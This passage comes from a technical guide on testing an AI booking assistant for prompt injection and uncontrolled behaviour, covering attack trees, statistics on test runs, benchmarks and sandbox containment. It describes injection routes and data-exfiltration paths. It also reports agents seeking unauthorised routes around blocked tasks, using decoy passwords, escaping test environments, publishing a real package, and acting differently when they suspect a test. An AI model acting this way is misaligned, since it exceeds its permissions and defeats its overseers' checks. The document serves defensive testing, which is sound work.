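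Tests that cover every leaf can still miss a failure that depends on a combination of leaves. Suppose the developer adds web pages as a third way in, and the recipient list accepts anyone who has written to support. The list would block an email to an unfamiliar address given on a hostile web page, but it would let the same record go to a malicious customer. Someone who tested outgoing email only with the web page would wrongly mark that exit as closed.

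A tree soon has too many paths to test them all. With five choices and four options for each, it has 1,024 paths. However, 16 well-chosen tests can cover every pair of options, which exposes any consistent failure that depends on only two of the choices.

The developer can also split the tree at a step that every path uses. A tree with 20 ways in and ten exits has 200 paths, but the developer can cover both halves with 20 tests of the hijack and ten of the exits. A few end-to-end tests then check whether the halves affect each other, as they do with the recipient list.

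*AgentLens* reduces the number of paths automatically. It drops any path that lies entirely inside a longer one, then keeps one path from each group with the same entry point, critical operation and weaknesses. It ranks the remaining paths by

priority = 0.7 × severity − 0.3 × length.

Severity is the sum of the scores for all the weaknesses on the path. The method divides severity and length by the highest value found on any remaining path. This formula can rank a harder attack above an easier one. Suppose only two paths remain, one with two steps and a single weakness that scores 9, and the other with five steps and three weaknesses that score 5 each. The short path gets 0.7 × 9/15 − 0.3 × 2/5 = 0.30 and the long one gets 0.7 × 15/15 − 0.3 × 5/5 = 0.40, although an attacker on the long path may need all three weaknesses. The researchers tested every remaining path, so the ranking didn't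 affect their results. A developer with less time would do better to start with the paths that contribute most to the risk at the root.

### How many runs are enough

A model can respond differently to the same text, so one clean run proves little. If the assistant never fails in *n* independent runs, the highest failure rate that the runs leave open at 95 per cent confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

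| Runs without a failure | Highest rate still open |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A 3 per cent failure rate would be far too high for the booking platform, because with 200 clean-up requests a year the assistant would almost certainly cancel paid bookings at least once. If the assistant issued one wrong command in 1,000, the rate used earlier, 100 test runs would miss the problem about 90 per cent of the time. The developer would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, but only a few runs to check that a read-only account blocks the command.

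Comparing failure rates with and without a defence also takes more runs than it might seem. Suppose the assistant fails ten times in 100 runs without a filter and four times in 100 with one. If the filter had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight.

The developer also needs to test many different malicious emails, because sending the same one 100 times measures the failure rate only for that email. Even a varied set contains only attacks written beforehand. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks broke defences that had blocked nearly every attack in a fixed set. A fixed set is useful for comparing two versions of the assistant, but the 3 per cent limit does not apply to an attacker who adapts. Estimating that risk requires a person or program to revise the attack after each result.

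### What a single call to the model can show

The b³ benchmark, which Bazinska and colleagues first published in October 2025, uses a fixed set of unusually strong attacks. Each of its single-call tests, called threat snapshots, contains all the text the model is about to receive, the attacker's aim, the place where the hostile text goes and a rule for scoring the response from 0 to 1. In one snapshot, a coding assistant reviews a change, and the hostile text is in a rules file that the team downloaded. The score depends on how much of the attacker's code appears in the assistant's proposed fix.

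The benchmark covers ten agents at three levels of protection. The first level has a basic prompt, the second has a stricter prompt and often more harmless material around the attack, and the third adds a check in which the same model judges the output.

The attacks came from a game in which 947 people tried to defeat the ten agents, running on seven models. They produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. Bazinska and colleagues replayed the successful attacks on all seven models and kept the 210 strongest, which scored 0.56 on average. They withheld the strongest attacks from the public dataset, where the average is 0.18, so a developer who uses it runs a much easier test.

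In a later revision, each of the 34 models faces 21 attacks in each of 30 snapshots, five times over, for a total of 3,150 attacked calls. The main findings are:

- The benefit of reasoning, mentioned earlier, did not extend to the smallest models, such as GPT-5 nano.
- Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was among the most secure.
- Models available only through their suppliers generally did better than downloadable ones. The comparison is uneven, because suppliers often add filters of their own.
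- More capable models tended to be more secure, yet the two most capable ranked only eighth and 14th.
- The order changed with the type of task. For the booking assistant, the results for hostile content that triggers a tool call matter more than the overall ranking.

The selection of attacks may also favour newer models, because the 210 attacks had worked on seven older models and nobody adapted them to the models released since. The ranking stayed stable when Bazinska and colleagues varied the selection, but testing with a fixed selection cannot show how well a model resists attacks adapted to its defences.

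Testing one model call at a time leaves out most of the attack path. Each test starts with the hostile text already in the model's context, so the score doesn't measure whether the agent would have found the document containing it. The test ends with the model's response, before a recipient list or an approval step could block the action.

Bazinska and colleagues suggest joining snapshots into a chain to represent longer attacks. In their example, a hostile web page makes a research agent write a false report, which makes a trading agent buy shares. They propose using the lowest score in the chain as a lower bound on the total risk, since other routes may also work. But if the scores are probabilities, the lowest one is an upper bound on the risk from the chain itself. If two steps each work half the time, independently, the chain works a quarter of the time, but the proposed rule gives one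 half.

### Tests of whole runs

*ASEval* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests OpenClaw over multi-turn conversations. Each test has a prepared workspace, a script of user messages, a plan for where the hostile text appears and a target risk. These parts closely match the conversion rule. For breadth, *ASEval* combines six kinds of work, such as file management and software development, with a list of agent risks. It has 1,512 attack tests and 742 harmless ones. The harmless ones check that the agent can still do its job.

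The researchers ran the attack tests three times on each of 11 models. On average, 47.4 per cent of the tests designed specifically for agents caused the target harm at least once, but only 21.8 per cent did so in all three runs. Their figures imply that running each test once would have found the harm in about 34 per cent of them. Even the safest model, GPT-5.4, failed at least once in 15.2 per cent of these tests.

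Across all the attack tests, attacks spread over several turns caused harm most often, in 51.3 per cent of cases, compared with 40.9 per cent for attacks in a single user message and 13.6 per cent for attacks in a single tool result. The tool-result figure may be low partly because an agent receives the hostile text only if it opens the right file or page. A test of the booking assistant should therefore log whether the assistant received the text and what it did with it.

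A language model judged each run from its complete record. When Ma and colleagues compared its verdicts with human judgements on 200 runs, it had missed two of 50 harmful runs and raised false alarms on five of 150 safe ones. That is good agreement, but false alarms can outnumber correct ones when failures are rare. If the assistant failed in ten of 1,000 runs, the same error rates would give about ten correct alarms and 33 false ones. For the six tests above, the developer can avoid this problem by checking the database and server logs directly.

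*AgentLens* comes closer to deriving tests from a tree, because it turns each path in its graph into a test conversation. In five open-source coding agents, 70 paths led to 44 confirmed flaws, and audits averaged about 40 minutes per agent. The number of suspected weaknesses did not reliably predict the number of paths. Goose had 303 components with suspected weaknesses but only 12 paths, while Aider had 60 such components and 19 paths.

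On a set of 20 known OpenClaw flaws, the method found 15 and raised no false alarms. Without the method, the same language model found at most two. The flaws were public, so the model may have seen some in training. Nobody knows how many flaws remain in the five coding agents.

In a test of goal hijacking, the scripted user should make only requests that an honest user would make. In one of the Aider tests, a project file contained an address inside a private network, and Aider requested it after the user confirmed, because no component checked where the address led. The scripted user had also asked Aider to fetch that address, so the test proves that the check is missing but not that a hostile file alone would be enough to cause the request.

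Other methods do not run tests. Leo and colleagues' system drafts attack trees for defenders but does not attack a running target. *Towards Leveraging LLMs to Generate Abstract Penetration Test Cases from Software Architecture* (2026) describes a way to draft outline tests from a system's design, but leaves the use of threat and attacker models to future work.

### A tree as the tester's guide

A language model can also carry out the tests, guided by an attack tree. Nakano, Fayyazi and colleagues (2025) tried this on ordinary computers rather than AI agents in *Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees*. Penetration testing means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses.

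Their tree contains 30 techniques from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. Each one has a description, a status, a list of findings and a fixed set of possible next steps. The model proposes commands for the current step and summarises the output. It then chooses the next step from the fixed set if the current one succeeds, or goes back and chooses another if it fails. In PentestGPT, the tool used for comparison, the model itself writes and updates the tree.

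The researchers used ten practice computers with 103 subtasks between them:

| Model | Subtasks completed with the fixed tree | With PentestGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 71.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 72.8% | 16.5% |
| GPT-4 | 78.6% | 75.7% |

Some of these figures are a few points lower in the paper's results table, but the comparison is much the same. The two weaker models gained the most. With PentestGPT they often repeated steps they had already completed, such as a scan. GPT-4 gained only three subtasks, but it worked faster. On one easy computer it completed all six subtasks either way, using 31 queries with the fixed tree and 112 without it.

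All three models are now old, and GPT-4's small gain suggests that a fixed tree may add little to a stronger model's success rate. The tree can still limit a tester to agreed actions and record which ones the tester has tried. Nakano and colleagues recommend it for audits of a particular threat model and for safety-critical tests. A tester limited to the tree can't find techniques missing from it, so the developer should reserve some time for an unguided search.

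### Testing for uncontrolled behaviour

To test for uncontrolled behaviour, the developer has to create conditions in which the assistant might exceed its authority and see whether it does, because there is no attack to insert. For simple errors, this means giving the assistant many ordinary requests, as in the wrong-cancellation test. To find out whether it looks for unauthorised routes, the developer needs to give it tasks that it cannot complete in the permitted way.

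Each impossible task should be paired with a possible version that is otherwise identical. For example, the assistant's account can cancel the booking in one version but not in the other. If the assistant opens the password file only in the impossible version, the blocked task probably prompted it to look for another route. The correct response to the impossible version is to stop and report the problem, so the instructions must allow that answer. If the assistant looks for another route in 2 per cent of impossible tasks, the developer needs about 150 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing this at least once.

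A decoy credential is a password that opens nothing of value and raises an alarm when anyone uses it. The assistant might open the file that contains it for an innocent reason, such as listing the folder's contents, but trying to log in with it is a clear failure, even if the login doesn't work.

Simulated services let the assistant continue after such a step without harming anyone. A fake database can accept the decoy password and record what the assistant does next. If every forbidden route returned an error, the developer would learn that the assistant looked for a way around the restriction but not how far it would go.

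However, the model may recognise the test from clues such as invented customers with similar names, an empty mailbox or a conveniently placed password. A model that suspects a test may behave more carefully than usual, or less carefully because it believes nothing is real. Claude Mythos 5, for example, kept writing that the internet was simulated while it published a real package. It is therefore hard to predict whether the test will understate or overstate the risk.

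The developer can make the test more realistic by copying the structure of real bookings and emails and replacing the personal details. The developer can also repeat some runs with an obvious sign of testing added or removed to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Runs in which the model writes that it may be in a test should be reported separately. In some of the remaining runs, the model may have suspected a test without writing it down.

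*Shadow mode* offers more realistic conditions. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes it as running the agent on real inputs while blocking external writes and irreversible actions. The records can supply cases for later tests. On the booking platform, the program would also have to block outgoing web requests, including those that only load an image. Blocking an action can also change what the assistant does next. An error message might make it look for another route, while a false report of success would hide how it responds to a refusal.

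### Containing the tests

The 2026 tests at OpenAI and Anthropic that reached other companies' systems show that instructions to the model are not containment. Before testing the booking assistant, the developer should put these limits in place:

- **Separate machine.** The test machine holds no real passwords, customer data or access to the developer's accounts. Every run starts from a fresh copy, as it does in Ma and colleagues' tests.
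- **No open network.** The network blocks all connections by default. The assistant still needs to reach Claude, so a relay on another machine forwards calls to the model and nothing else. The developer tries to reach the internet from inside before each session.
- **No shared storage.** Parallel runs cannot write to the same package store, folder or message service, so agents cannot build a message board as they did in the Hugging Face incident.
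- **Private components.** Hostile test skills and packages stay in a private store, where no stranger's computer can install them.
- **Automatic stop.** Any unexpected connection ends the run. A person investigates before testing resumes, and the program also limits time, steps and spending.

For high-risk deployments, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends documenting the attacker's capabilities, the tools available, any permitted social engineering (deceiving people) and what counts as success. The developer should also record who can stop a test and whom to contact if it affects another company.

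Some exits cannot be fully simulated. For example, whether an image in a reply leaks data depends on how the real Telegram app loads it. The developer can test this separately with the assumed-hijack script, one invented record and a server they own. No model chooses the actions, so the test cannot turn into a search for other targets.

### Putting the results back into the tree

Suppose the developer has turned on the sandbox, the recipient list and the reply filter, which lowers the score for IS6 to 3. The assumed-hijack script then sends a record out through the browser. The developer adds the browser as a new leaf with a high residual likelihood. If an attacker needs only low or moderate skill to use it, the score for IS6 returns to 9. The leaf also belongs in the trees for stolen keys and source code, because those could be sent out through the browser too.

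A failure should change the tree more than a pass does, because one genuine failure proves that a path exists, while a series of passes only narrows the range for a leaf's value. The developer should also check what else happened in a run that passed, since it may reveal a step that no tree contains. In Ma and colleagues' results, 14 per cent of the cases that never produced their target harm still scored below 4 out of 5 for general safety.

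Van hamme and colleagues suggest that results from attack tests and operating logs could improve their expert ratings. For this to work, each result needs to be recorded with the model version, the defences that were on, the number of runs and the kind of attacker. Otherwise, a later developer could not tell whether "no failures" came from ten improvised emails or 1,000 adaptive attempts.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends linking each finding to a threat category and an invariant, which is a condition that must always hold. For IS6, the invariant could be that a session answering one customer never reads another customer's records. After fixing a failure, the developer keeps the test that found it and adds variations, since a fix may block only the original wording.

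A change to the assistant can make earlier results unreliable, and the tree helps to identify which tests to repeat:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version | Hostile emails, wrong cancellations and decoy passwords |
| New tool or plugin | Every exit, and tests of the component itself |
| Wider permissions | Every path that uses the account or credential |
| Changed defence | The tests for that defence, on and off |
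| Newly reported attack technique | Paths through the objective that the technique serves |

When the assistant gets a new tool, the developer also needs to review the system map before any testing begins. If the new tool is a calendar, for example, strangers can send the assistant text in invitations, and the assistant can send out booking details in invitations of its own. The old tests would cover neither route, because the attack tree they came from has no leaf for a calendar.
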